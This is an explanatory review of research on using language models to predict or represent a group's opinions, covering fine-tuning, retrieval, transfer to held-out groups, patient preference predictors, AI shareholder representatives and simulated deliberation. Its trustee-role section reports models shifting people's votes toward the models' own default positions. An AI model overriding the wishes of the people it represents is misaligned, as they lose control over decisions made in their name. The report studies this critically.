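Side effects vary with the method and need testing each time. The original model scored 8.32 on MT-Bench, a general test of instruction following, and the versions that Mondal and colleagues fine-tuned scored between 8.21 and 8.33. Some of the cultural adapters described earlier did much more damage.

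The choice of method will often depend on how easily information can be updated or withdrawn. Members' views on a pay offer can change within a week, and a community that agreed to share interviews may later withdraw its permission. Replacing or deleting a file is much simpler than retraining a model. Neither deletion nor retraining removes what the model learned about the community before the organisation started using the model.

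Fine-tuning has practical advantages too. Mondal and colleagues recommend it for small models that don't follow prompts well and for services that must answer quickly. This might apply to a union that wants to run a small model on its own computers so that members' data never reach a vendor.

### Using the methods together

One system can use both retrieval and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning suits information that changes slowly, such as members' usual concerns, while retrieval can supply the latest poll and the terms of the current offer. One can also fine-tune a model on prompts that contain retrieved passages, so that it learns to use them. Gudiño-Rosero proposed a method of this kind, RAFT, as a next step for predicting voters' preferences but did not test it.

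An organisation can start with little work by putting rubrics in the prompt and checking whether members prefer the answers. If they do, it can use the same rubrics to create training pairs once it has enough conversations.

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) describes a method between fine-tuning and prompting. A language model turns each question and possible answer into an embedding, and a small separate module is trained in advance on many groups to predict a group's preferences from these embeddings. For a new group, the module needs only a few of that group's known preferences as input and no further training, so adding or updating a group is nearly as easy as changing a prompt.

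An organisation can fine-tune a model on part of a poll and use the rest to correct the model's estimates, but the two parts must come from different people. Choi and colleagues show that a model that has memorised the answers of the people it was trained on predicts those answers perfectly, so a correction based on the same people removes no error, however wrong the model is about everyone else. If the union has polled 1,000 members, it should set some of them aside before training. Findings by Krsteski and colleagues suggest setting aside more than half if the main aim is an accurate percentage.

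## Do the fixes work for groups that were not used to build them?

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on a poll of a hospital workers' union in one European country, and the poll recorded only the members' jobs. The developer may want to offer the model to other organisations. That makes sense only if the model also works for held-out groups, whose data the developer did not use. How likely this is depends on how much the new group has in common with the original one.

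| New group | Example | What the training data may already contain about it |
|---|---|---|
| Another slice of the same surveyed population | Members over 60 | The same people's answers, counted under their jobs |
| Another country | Hospital workers in Kenya | Other people's answers to the same questions |
| A community defined by membership or role | A tenants' association | Probably nothing |
| A group no survey label describes | Porters who also care for a disabled parent | A few of the same people, but no way to pick them out |

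A fix can carry over to a new group as knowledge or only as a method. If knowledge carries over, training improves the model's predictions of the new group's answers even when the model is given only the group's name. If only the method carries over, the developer can repeat the procedure but has to collect data from each new group. With retrieval, only the method carries over in nearly all cases. The search program works as well for tenants as for a union, but someone has to add the tenants' views to the collection, and existing collections cover some countries much better than others. Fine-tuning on surveys could also carry over knowledge.

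### New slices of the same population

The best-known evidence on whether fine-tuning works for new groups comes from SubPOP, a survey data set that Suh and colleagues used to fine-tune Llama-2-7B. They trained the model on 22 groups of Americans and tested it on 23 others, using OpinionQA questions that were also absent from the training data. The four age groups among those 23 are a good test because none of the training groups was defined by age.

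For people aged 65 and over, the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.195 to 0.115, and the human floor was 0.013. The share of the closable gap that training removed is

(0.195 − 0.115) / (0.195 − 0.013) = 0.080 / 0.182 ≈ 44%

The four age groups averaged 44.7%, almost as high as the 46.7% for the groups in the training data. All 23 held-out groups together averaged 43.1%, with more variation.

| Held-out group | Human floor | Before training | After training | Share of gap closed |
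|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.026 | 0.208 | 0.107 | 55% |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.023 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 55% |
| Party: "something else" | 0.026 | 0.162 | 0.092 | 51% |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.115 | 44% |
| Roman Catholic | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.098 | 37% |
| Religion: Orthodox | 0.083 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 30% |
| Race: "other" | 0.050 | 0.180 | 0.144 | 28% |

Suh and colleagues suspect that the model did badly on "other" race because the category combines people of very different backgrounds, so its label carries little information about them. That can't be the whole explanation, since the model did better on the equally vague party category "something else" than on most groups.

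The name-swapping test described earlier also supports transfer to new groups. The model was trained on only two of the six education levels but reproduced the human ordering of all six. It did much the same for age, although no training group had an age label, so it must have learned most of its information about age from its original training text. Before fine-tuning, it showed no such pattern when the prompt named an age group, so survey training seems to have taught it to use information it already had. If so, transfer should be weakest for groups that left little text, which are often the groups a developer most wants to add.

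### How new were the new groups?

These groups overlapped heavily with the groups used in training. Men and women were both training groups, and together they made up about 99% of one Pew wave, so nearly everyone aged 65 and over counted towards at least one training target. The model had not seen these groups' answers to the test questions, but it had learned from answers to thousands of other questions given by similar people, and often by the same people. Some of the new labels are also similar to training labels, such as "very conservative" and "conservative".

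Suh and colleagues report General Social Survey results only for the 22 training groups, so all the evidence for held-out groups comes from Pew's panel.

A more serious problem is that the pooled baseline is missing here too, from both the main tables and the appendix. Some of the improvement could therefore be a general move towards American public opinion.

A forecast that gave everyone the national answer should be much more accurate for moderates than for people at either end of the political scale. In the table, though, the distance after training was 0.107 for the very conservative and 0.111 for the very liberal, not much worse than the 0.094 for moderates. This suggests that the model adapted to these groups, but it doesn't show by how much. Pew releases individual answers, so anyone could calculate the missing baseline without training a model, by measuring how far the national answer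 is from each group's answer.

### New experiments on the same population

A developer can also test a model on the same population with different questions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, all with representative US samples. In a typical experiment, participants read different versions of a text and then answer the same questions. They trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

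The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. The last column is 100 minus the average error for individuals, as a percentage of the answer scale.

| Method | Wasserstein distance | Accuracy for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.203 | 61.2 |
| Original model | 0.205 | 72.9 |
| Original model, told to reason first | 0.166 | 72.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.151 | 69.5 |
| DPO | 0.181 | 74.0 |
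| Resampled human answers | 0.125 | – |

Supervised fine-tuning closed about two thirds of the gap between the original model and resampled human answers. It made predictions for individuals slightly worse, as one would expect when a model's answers become more varied. But telling the original model to reason before answering achieved nearly three quarters of the same reduction in distance without any training. Much of the apparent transfer from the other 170 experiments may therefore reflect an ability the model already had.

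Transfer within an experiment was much stronger. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on some versions of a text, with written reasons added to the training answers, reduced its distance on unseen versions from 0.219 to 0.063, lower than the distance for resampled human answers (0.090). For new questions within known experiments, the distance fell from 0.224 to 0.114.

The 0.063 is less impressive than it looks because the training data showed how other participants had answered the same question after reading a different text. If the texts changed people's answers only a little, repeating the answers in the training data would have scored very well, but Kolluri and colleagues don't report that score. They also point out that they tested no populations outside the United States.

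### New countries

Ziaei and da Silva and colleagues held out questions but not countries. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) held out both in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They used country-level World Values Survey results and trained on 46 countries, none of them African. The test countries included eight in Africa, among them Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria, and 11 middle-income countries from several continents. Two countries were in both groups. They trained with LoRA and the forward KL loss, nearly the same method as SubPOP's.

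The study also includes a name-swapping test. In some runs, the researchers replaced the country in the prompt with a random other one.

The table gives results for the eight African countries. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match. "Known questions" are those for which the model had seen other countries' answers in training. The new questions are all about politics.

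| Model and questions | Before training | Trained, wrong country named | Trained, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained, known questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Llama 3 8B, post-trained, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Llama 3 8B, base, known questions | 0.768 | 0.823 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3 8B, base, new questions | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.773 |

In the top row, training raised the score by 0.231, and 0.176 of that remained when the prompt named the wrong country. About three quarters of the improvement therefore did not depend on knowing which country the question was about. The true share may be higher, because a wrong name can mislead a model, and a prompt with no country might have scored higher.

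That fraction depends heavily on how poorly the model did before training. Averaged over all the tests, naming the right country instead of a wrong one added between 0.015 and 0.037 for each of the seven models. The rest of the improvement ranged from 0.022 to 0.173 and was largest for the post-trained Llama, which started with the lowest score. Training seems to have corrected a general fault in how the models spread their probability over the options, and to have made them slightly more sensitive to the country. The base model had less of the fault, so it gained much less, and almost nothing on new questions in new countries.

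The Llama models and two older Vicuna models did worse on new questions than on new countries, while three distilled Qwen models showed little difference. The post-trained Llama scored 0.881 on known questions in new countries in Africa, but 0.777 on new questions in the countries it had trained on. This gap would make sense if the models had mostly learned how people tend to answer particular questions. A model trained on other unions' answers about a four-day week might then predict a new union's answer to that question fairly well without knowing anything about the union.

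Cao and colleagues also used the average answer of the 46 training countries as a baseline, which comes close to settling whether the fixes work for new groups. It scored 0.509 on known questions in Africa, worse than the untrained models. That is hard to believe, because a trained model with the wrong country in its prompt scored 0.826 and should do little better than the average. The baseline needs recalculating before anyone relies on it.

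The trained models' predictions also varied less from country to country than people's answers did. Training even made the post-trained Llama's predictions more alike across countries. Cao and colleagues advise against using such models to simulate survey results for now.

### A few answers from the new group

If a model can infer little from a group's name, some of the group's own answers may help more. *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO) trains a small module to use such answers.

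1. Join each survey question to each of its possible answers, and have a language model turn the combined text into a vector, x. Pair each vector with y, the share of the group that chose that answer.
2. Pick one of the training groups at random and split its questions at random into a context set and a target set. The module receives both x and y for the context, but only x for the targets.
3. Have the module predict the missing shares, and adjust its weights to make the real shares more probable.
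4. Repeat with other groups and other splits, so that the amount of context keeps changing.
5. For a new group, fill the context with the answers it has already given, and take the module's predictions for the remaining questions. No weights change at this stage.

If a group has n pairs and the first m form the context C, the loss for one round is

−[ ln p(yₘ₊₁ | xₘ₊₁, C) + … + ln p(yₙ | xₙ, C) ]

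The module is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, but its designers removed the part that records the order of the input. The order of the known answers therefore does not affect its predictions. When predicting each target, the module can use the known answers but not the other targets.

Suppose the union's members want shorter shifts and object to weekend work. The module may have learned from other groups that people with those preferences usually also favour a four-day week. It can then predict that most members would support one, without any information about unions.

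Zhao, Dang and Grover tested their module, GPO, on groups left out of its training, using the 22 US groups and 14 countries. They trained it on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and gave it 15 or 20 answered questions from each of the others. With vectors from Alpaca-7B, GPO scored 0.920, 0.926 and 0.946 for held-out US groups at the three training shares, where 1 is a perfect match. On average, it scored 7.1% higher than the best alternative for US groups and 8.4% higher for countries.

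When the researchers also added a description of the group to the input, the scores fell to 0.900, 0.916 and 0.926. They suggest that the module, unlike a language model, lacks the general knowledge to interpret a description of an unfamiliar group. Not needing a description is an advantage for groups without a label. The porters who care for a disabled parent, for example, could just answer 15 questions.

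But the survey questions were the same for training groups and test groups. When the module predicted how Hindus in America would answer a question about climate change, it had already learned how several other groups of Americans answered it. Most of the methods it was compared with learned only from the test group's own 15 or 20 answers. The runner-up on the US questions was a language model also trained on other groups' answers.

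Averaging the training groups' answers to each question would have shown how much of GPO's advantage came from this, but the paper doesn't include that baseline. It does show that the module's predictions for one question varied by group and that the score for Nigeria rose with fewer than ten known answers, so the module was adapting to some extent.

Later work on this idea has mostly moved from groups to individual users, and from survey shares to choices between two replies. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) adapted GPO to output a single number indicating which of two replies a person preferred. According to *P-GenRM* (2026), SynthesizeMe's own method has a language model guess the reasons behind a user's past choices and write a persona from them. The method then puts the persona and the most informative of those choices in the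 prompt. *P-GenRM* also lists variational preference learning, which infers a hidden variable for each user from a few choices. All of these methods still need data from every new user.

### Online communities

Surveys seldom have a label for communities that people join, such as a tenants' association or a union. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) tested models on 6,919 such communities, all subreddits. Each of the 12,149 test items has a post, about four comments on it, and a community profile that GPT-4o wrote from popular posts and comments. In one task, the model has to pick the comment the community liked best.

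The 17 models in the main results were not good at this. The best, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3% of the time, and GPT-4o 38.6%, when guessing would give about 25%. In another task, the models had to estimate the share of support each comment received. Grok-4 ranked the comments best, but its rank correlation with the real order was only 0.17.

Accuracy was lower for communities with few subscribers. Small communities probably left less text for the models to learn from. They also have fewer voters, so their votes are a noisier record of what members like. Lin and Wei don't separate these two explanations.

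All the models compared did better with a written summary of the community than with its basic details alone, and better still with raw conversations. This supports retrieval as a method that works for many communities, provided that someone collects the text. However, the profiles draw partly on the most popular comments in individual threads. If those threads included the one in the test item, the extra context could have contained hints about the winning comment as well as information about the community.

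In a further check, the model sees a post, the comments and how much support each received, and has to name the subreddit. Without the support figures, DeepSeek-V3 kept 94% of its accuracy and GPT-4o kept 92%. They were mostly recognising the topic, so a model can seem to know a community while knowing little about what its members prefer.

Lin and Wei also tested whether training on communities transfers to a different kind of group. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the Reddit preferences and had it predict how individuals answered the surveys in the SocioBench benchmark. The fine-tuned model predicted the answers better than the original model did with a description of each person in its prompt.

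The improvement on the surveys may not show long-range transfer from Reddit voters to survey respondents. It was measured by comparing a trained model with an untrained one, and training on thousands of multiple-choice items can improve a model's answers to such questions in general. Lin and Wei could test this by training a second copy on the same items with the community profiles shuffled. If that copy did equally well on the surveys, the improvement would not have come from learning about communities.

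### Borrowing people from other data sets

A developer who has no survey of the new group might use records of similar people from another source. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, tried this with film reviews, shopping histories and other surveys. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read each person's records, wrote a short persona and guessed traits such as age, sex and party. To simulate a group, the researchers chose the 30 personas whose guessed traits matched it with the highest confidence. The model estimated the answer percentages for each question once per persona, and the researchers averaged these estimates.

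The table gives the error, measured by total variation distance, for five US surveys. The first three columns of figures are for prompts without a persona. In the third, the prompt gives only the group's label, such as "You are male".

| Survey | No information | Country only | Group's label | Personas from shopping | Personas from film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.163 | 0.169 |
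| OpinionQA, guns | 0.189 | 0.173 | 0.178 | 0.189 | 0.197 |
| OpinionQA, gender | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.130 | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Experiment MP3DR | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.323 | 0.309 | 0.315 |
| Experiment NJ5DX | 0.241 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.208 | 0.203 |

The personas did worse than the bare label in 26 of the 30 combinations of data source and target survey, counting those that used personas from other surveys. Details about someone's taste in films apparently add little information about their views on guns, and may distract the model.

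The group label did not help much either. It beat a prompt that said only "You are from USA" in two of the five surveys, tied in one and did worse in two. For many groups, then, the model was about as accurate with the generic American prompt as with the group's label.

Much of the problem was that the model often guessed people's traits wrongly and so put personas in the wrong groups. A woman's shopping history, for example, might supply a persona for a group of men. For the three sources where the researchers knew people's real traits, they also assigned personas using those traits. This reduced the error in all 12 combinations, and the personas beat the label in six of them, up from one.

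Personas built from the target survey worked better. Lee and colleagues used 80% of the General Social Survey's questions to write personas that included people's real traits, then used the personas to predict answers to the rest. In three random splits, the personas had errors of 0.111, 0.139 and 0.153, compared with 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169 for the label alone. The advantage was especially large for the smallest groups. Like GPO, the method worked on new questions but needed answers from the people it was meant to represent.

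Neither Lee and colleagues nor Suh and colleagues tested combinations of traits, so groups like the porters with caring duties remain almost unstudied. Da Silva and colleagues found that training on SubPOP mostly lowered their score for groups defined by several traits at once. This is discouraging for the idea that a model fine-tuned on survey labels could be given a description of such a group and combine what it learned about porters and carers.

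### How to tell transfer from a move towards the average

One experiment could supply most of the comparisons that these studies lack. It needs a survey with individual answers, preferably one published after the language model's original training, so that the results can't have been in its training text.

The researchers would choose some groups to hold out and remove every member of those groups from the training data. If people aged 65 and over are held out, older Republicans must not count towards the training target for Republicans. The researchers would also hold out some questions, including enough on which the held-out group clearly differs from the population. On the other questions, the population's answer already predicts the group's answer almost perfectly.

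They would then score several predictions for the same held-out group and questions.

| Prediction | What a good score would show |
|---|---|
| The whole population's real answers | The group resembles everyone else |
| The real answers of the most similar training group | A simple substitute is good enough |
| Trained model, no group named | Training taught the model about the population |
| Trained model, wrong group named | The name hardly matters |
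| Model trained with shuffled group names | Training taught it the answer format and public opinion |
| Trained model, right group named | Transfer, if it beats all of the above |

The top two rows use real answers to the test questions, which a model would not have for a new question. This makes them hard to match, and a model could show some knowledge of the group without doing so. The other rows do not need these answers.

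The usual measure, the share of the closable gap, should give way to one that starts from the pooled baseline:

transfer = (W for the pooled baseline − W for the model) / (W for the pooled baseline − human floor)

Suppose training reduces a model's distance for a new group from 0.20 to 0.11, and the human floor is 0.02. The model has closed half of the closable gap (0.09 / 0.18 = 50%). But the pooled baseline, which assumes that the group agrees with everybody else, scores 0.10, slightly better than the trained model, so transfer is negative: (0.10 − 0.11) / (0.10 − 0.02), or about −13%.

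A second measure can detect knowledge of the group even when the model is wrong about the population. Say 50% of union members and 45% of the public favour a four-day week, a difference of 5 points. The model predicts 44% when the prompt names the union and 40% when it names no group. Both predictions are too low, but the difference of 4 points is nearly right. The researchers could plot the predicted differences against the real ones for every question and fit a line. A slope of 1 means the model gets the size of the differences right on average, and a slope of 0 means the group's name adds nothing useful. A slope above 1 means the model exaggerates the differences, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng found with untrained models. A general shift in the predictions towards public opinion affects both of them, so most of it cancels out in the difference.

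A fair baseline for methods that need some of the group's answers, such as GPO, is a simple rule that uses the same answers. The rule could find the training groups whose answers to those 15 questions are closest to the new group's, then average their answers to the next question.

The number of held-out groups matters more than the number of questions. Testing a model on five hundred questions about one new group shows only how it does with that group. The experiment would have to include many new groups of each kind, such as age bands, countries and associations, because success with one kind is weak evidence of success with the others.

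A union considering another organisation's model can run a small version of this test in an afternoon. It needs about 20 questions from its own polls, mostly ones on which its members differ from the public. It then asks the model to estimate the percentage of people giving each answer, once with the union named, once with no group named and once with an employers' association named. If the three sets of estimates are about the same, the model has no useful information about the union's members, however accurate it was for the groups used to build it.

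## Can a better-informed model replace asking the group?

If a model can distinguish the views of the union's members from the public's, and can estimate the members' views about as well as a small poll, the officers could consult the model instead of the members. Officers make far more decisions than they can poll members about, members tire of surveys, and a model can produce an estimate immediately.

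A group's officers lose little by asking a model if they would otherwise have guessed what the members want. Using the model is harder to justify when it replaces a ballot of the members, because they then don't get to vote.

### Adding a missing view to a discussion

The least demanding use of a model is to remind people of someone they have forgotten. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried this at a three-day student assembly on how a university should meet its climate targets. The 19 delegates had volunteered and already cared about sustainability, and no staff took part. A tool transcribed their small-group discussions, and GPT-4o used the transcript to invent three people the policies would affect, such as a facilities worker or a local business owner. The delegates picked one, and the tool wrote what that person would object to and find missing, along with a question for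 an expert panel.

Delegates rated the tool highest for starting discussion of missing perspectives and lowest for its questions, which some found too general. Two groups put forward versions of its questions about the cost to small businesses, but most of the generated questions went unused. Delegates also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them than before the assembly, but they had spent the day in other discussions too, and the study had no control group.

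This use doesn't require much accuracy, because the delegates could judge for themselves whether the cost to small businesses mattered, regardless of what share of real owners worry about it. GPT-4o had no evidence about those owners beyond its training. In DOCKETBench, however, personas also helped GPT-5 anticipate more of the points that real commenters raised.

Organisers might use the tool instead of inviting people, and one delegate warned that it could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". The facilities staff worked at the same university, so the organisers could have asked one of them to come. Fulay and Roy acknowledge that they didn't ask any staff or business owners whether the personas represented them.

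### Voting for people who rarely vote

A model that casts votes has to be right more often. Mutual fund investors usually leave voting at company meetings to the fund's manager. Some managers now let investors choose from a menu of voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors joined a Vanguard pilot. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor a model that learns from their stated values and policy preferences, through its prompt or fine-tuning. The Brazilian election study suggests that models can learn such preferences fairly well.

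The model estimates the probability that the investor would support a proposal, and the fund adds up these probabilities, weighted by the money each person has invested. Suppose three investors hold 60%, 30% and 10% of a fund, and their models give probabilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. Support for the proposal is

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.60

The paper also allows the fund to round each probability to a yes or a no first. The largest investor then counts as a no, and support falls to 40%. If the fund votes with the majority, the proposal passes under one rule and fails under the other, even though the predictions are the same.

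Nobody has tested the proposal yet. The best argument for it is that most small investors have no say now, so even an imperfect model might give them some. But the 2% figure is also evidence against it, because people who won't pick a policy from a menu may not take the time to train a representative. A fund that built one for them anyway would be acting without their permission. Fulay and colleagues also warn that investors who delegate their votes may gradually stop understanding the issues, making it harder for them to notice the model's mistakes.

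### Predicting for patients who cannot answer

The case for prediction is strongest when nobody can ask the person. A patient in a persistent vegetative state can't say whether to continue tube feeding, and most people leave no written instructions. Relatives or other surrogates often have to choose what the patient would have chosen, and they often get it wrong. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes 16 studies in which 2,595 surrogates guessed a patient's choices in hypothetical scenarios. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a systematic review that put surrogates' accuracy at 68%.

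In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a group-based predictor of patients' treatment choices. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey a large sample of people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would have chosen. The main objection, given in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, is that treatment decisions should follow the patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or income. For example, a 26-year-old woman may want something that most women her age do not.

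*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model fine-tuned on a patient's own emails, health records or answers to questions about treatment. Some critics of predictors say that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If a husband correctly reports what his wife recently told him she wanted, he respects her wishes even if he never understood her reasons.

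A harder objection is that people may care how others work out their wishes. A patient might not want a hospital to infer her choices from her social media posts, even if the inference is correct. Earp and colleagues would let people decide in advance whether to have a preference predictor and which data it may use. That would respect the wishes of people who plan ahead, but the predictor is mainly for patients who didn't.

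Some evidence suggests that such predictors could be accurate enough to be useful. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that another team's prototype, which used somewhat different machine-learning methods, was right up to 70.6% of the time. This is close to the surrogates' 68%, but the two figures come from different studies, so they don't show which would do better for the same patients. It would also help to compare the predictors with a pooled baseline, which here would predict the most common choice for every patient.

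In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates should decide how treatment decisions are made. The prediction would be evidence for someone who already has the authority to decide. The union's officers can't use this argument to justify predicting members' preferences instead of asking, because the members can still speak for themselves.

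### Flattened groups

A model may also represent a group as simpler than it is. Wang and colleagues found that personas often sound like outsiders and that they sound too much like one another. Across 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to take only three of five possible positions. Nonbinary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns, while real participants talked about using more than one set of pronouns and about disputes over who counts as nonbinary. Making GPT-4's output more random did not solve this. At a temperature of 1.4, it began to write nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

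Wang and colleagues connect this to a history of outsiders speaking for marginalised groups. Relatives and carers of autistic people, for example, have often pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people's own wishes for accommodation and less stigma went unheard. A model that repeats the most common account of a group could do similar harm.

A better-informed model might do better than these personas, which had only a group label to go on. In the same study, prompts with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" often produced answers closer to what Black participants wrote than the label "Black man" did. Wang and colleagues doubt that newer models will escape the problem, because training rewards the most likely text. Their argument is too strong for the same reason as Ziaei's about cross-entropy, but the loss of variation in survey-trained models' answers shows that more information about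 a group doesn't reliably fix the problem.

Wang and colleagues accept that models can supplement people, for instance in pilot studies or when taking part would distress participants. They also found that group labels aren't necessary for collecting a wide range of ideas. Personas based on political views, astrological signs, or details such as pets and favourite meals produced at least as much variety as those based on race or gender. This supports one student delegate's suggestion that the empty-chair tool should list missing points instead of presenting invented people.

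### Predictions and permission

Even an accurate prediction that 80% of the union's members would vote to strike doesn't authorise a strike, because the members haven't voted.

An officer could reply that a poll doesn't authorise anything either, and that unions act on polls, conversations and guesses between ballots. This is fair for everyday decisions, since members can authorise officers to use their judgement and vote them out if they use it badly. Officers who rely on a model should therefore tell members they used one and remain responsible for the decision.

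Fulay, Demir and colleagues try to build accountability into the model. Each investor would receive a notice explaining every vote and could correct the model. This gives real control to people who signed up and read the notices, but none to people who never agreed to take part.

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) distinguishes between using a model's output in a group discussion as material for people's own reasoning and counting it as a participant's contribution with weight of its own. He thinks current models are fit only for the first use, and criticises the empty-chair tool for relying on the second. But he approves of prompts that help people notice considerations they have missed, which is mostly what the tool did. Fulay and Roy likewise recommend presenting the tool as a way to start discussion, not as a replacement for anyone.

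### When discussion changes people's minds

Even an accurate prediction of members' current views may not show what they would want after discussing the employer's finances together. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers a survey, learns about and discusses the issue, then answers again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), substantial changes in the average opinion are not uncommon.

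A developer could also try to simulate the discussion. Flechtner tested this on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, using groups of five agents and 11 configurations of models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each agent rated a list of considerations and ranked policies, took part in two rounds of discussion, and then answered again. Of the 1,980 runs, 660 were controls with no discussion.

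The table shows how far apart the participants' answers were, as the average distance between pairs.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| People in the assemblies | 18.78 | 17.57 |
| Models told to deliberate | 6.56 | 6.93 |
| Models also given rules for good deliberation | 6.51 | 6.77 |

The models began about a third as far apart as people did, and discussion moved them slightly further apart. However, in most runs all five agents were copies of one model with the same instructions and randomness switched off, so they could be expected to begin close together. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting gap to only about 9.5.

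Flechtner also measured whether people who share reasons come to share conclusions. For each pair of participants, let r₁ be the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and r₂ the correlation between their policy rankings. The Deliberative Reason Index is

DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average of |r₁ − r₂| over all pairs)

Suppose two union members largely agree about the considerations (r₁ = 0.8) but rank the policies quite differently (r₂ = 0.2). Their DRI is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. If discussion brings their rankings closer, so that r₂ is 0.7, their DRI rises to 0.8. Two members can also score well without agreeing, if they disagree about the considerations as much as they do about the policies.

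The index rose by 0.099 in the human assemblies and by about 0.029 among models given the rules for deliberation. The models did best on practical questions, such as what to do about a bridge, and got worse on some ethically contested ones, such as a policy on begging. Yet their discussions scored almost as high as people's for respect and justification (2.94 against 2.98 out of 4), so a polite, well-argued transcript is weak evidence that a simulation works.

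In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner assigned each agent a perspective. To create the perspectives, he sorted real participants' answers on each of three topics into five clusters and had a model describe each cluster's viewpoint. This raised the starting distance to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the index did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations (+0.066) but not about the policies (−0.008). In the human assemblies on those topics, agreement rose by 0.077 on considerations and 0.104 on policies.

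The design may explain part of this. Each description used the five considerations that most distinguished its cluster, so the personas were probably more extreme than the people they represented. The agents were also instructed to adopt their viewpoint consistently in both the discussion and the surveys, which discourages them from changing their minds. Flechtner did not test retrieval or fine-tuning, so a model trained on records of real deliberations might do better.

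Convergence is not a reliable test of a simulation. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) notes that discussion sometimes increases disagreement among people and sometimes reduces it, and that like-minded people can become more extreme. Comparing a simulation with a specific real event is more informative. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes such a test, using agents built from the 2017 Shin-Kori deliberative poll. The agents went through the same survey and discussion as the real panel, and the researchers compared the two sets of answers at each stage. The paper concludes that looking like a deliberation, matching a population's opinions and changing position because of what others say are separate properties, so evidence of one is not evidence of the others. On present evidence, a union still has to hold a meeting to learn what its members would think after it.

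### Following wishes or serving interests

Knowing what people want also doesn't settle what to do about it. Political theorists distinguish between a delegate, who votes as constituents would, and a trustee, who judges what is best for them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested both roles with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, using profiles of 100 imaginary Americans that GPT-4o wrote.

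As a delegate, the model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well a yes and a no vote would serve the person in the short and long term, from 0 to 100. One version combined the two estimates as

U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

and chose the vote with the higher U. Suppose the union's employer offers a four-day week with lower pay. For one member, the model scores accepting the offer at 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and rejecting it at 60 and 50.

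| Weight on the short term (α) | Accept | Reject | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 58 | Reject |
| 0.2 | 70 | 52 | Accept |

The vote changes at α = 0.5, although the member and the offer stay the same. A poll about the four-day week does not reveal the right value of α, so whoever builds the system has to choose it.

Fulay and colleagues compared the votes with each model's default, its vote when the prompt describes no particular person. The defaults tended to be liberal. The next table shows how often votes on contested policies matched the defaults, averaged over the models.

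| Profiles | Delegate | Trustee focused on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Republicans' votes could shift the most, since their predicted votes were furthest from the defaults. Careless or random voting would also have raised their figure, but only towards 50%. It reached 62%, so the models must have been pulling these votes towards their defaults. The effect on policy could be large, as support for more immigration rose from 59% of the profiles to 92%.

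The trustee role also appeared to help on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. Republican profiles' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%, and low-income profiles' from 79% to 88%. But the models' defaults matched the experts on all these questions, so the result doesn't show whether the models were reasoning well about people's interests or only moving towards their defaults again. The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could say whether the trustee had served them better.

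A union that uses a model for advice should ask it separately what members want and what would be good for them. If the union asks only for a recommendation, it can't tell when the model has overridden the members' wishes.

### Correcting predictions with some real answers

The correction described earlier uses a small sample of real answers, so it falls between relying on a model and polling everyone. A fuller example shows what the model must know for the correction to be worthwhile.

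Suppose half the union's members are nurses, of whom 60% favour a four-day week, and half are porters, of whom 40% do. True support is 50%. A random sample of 100 happens to include 60 nurses and 40 porters, who answer in these proportions, so the poll shows 52%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the estimate relies fully on the model (λ = 1). It is then the poll result plus the model's average for all members, minus its average for the sample.

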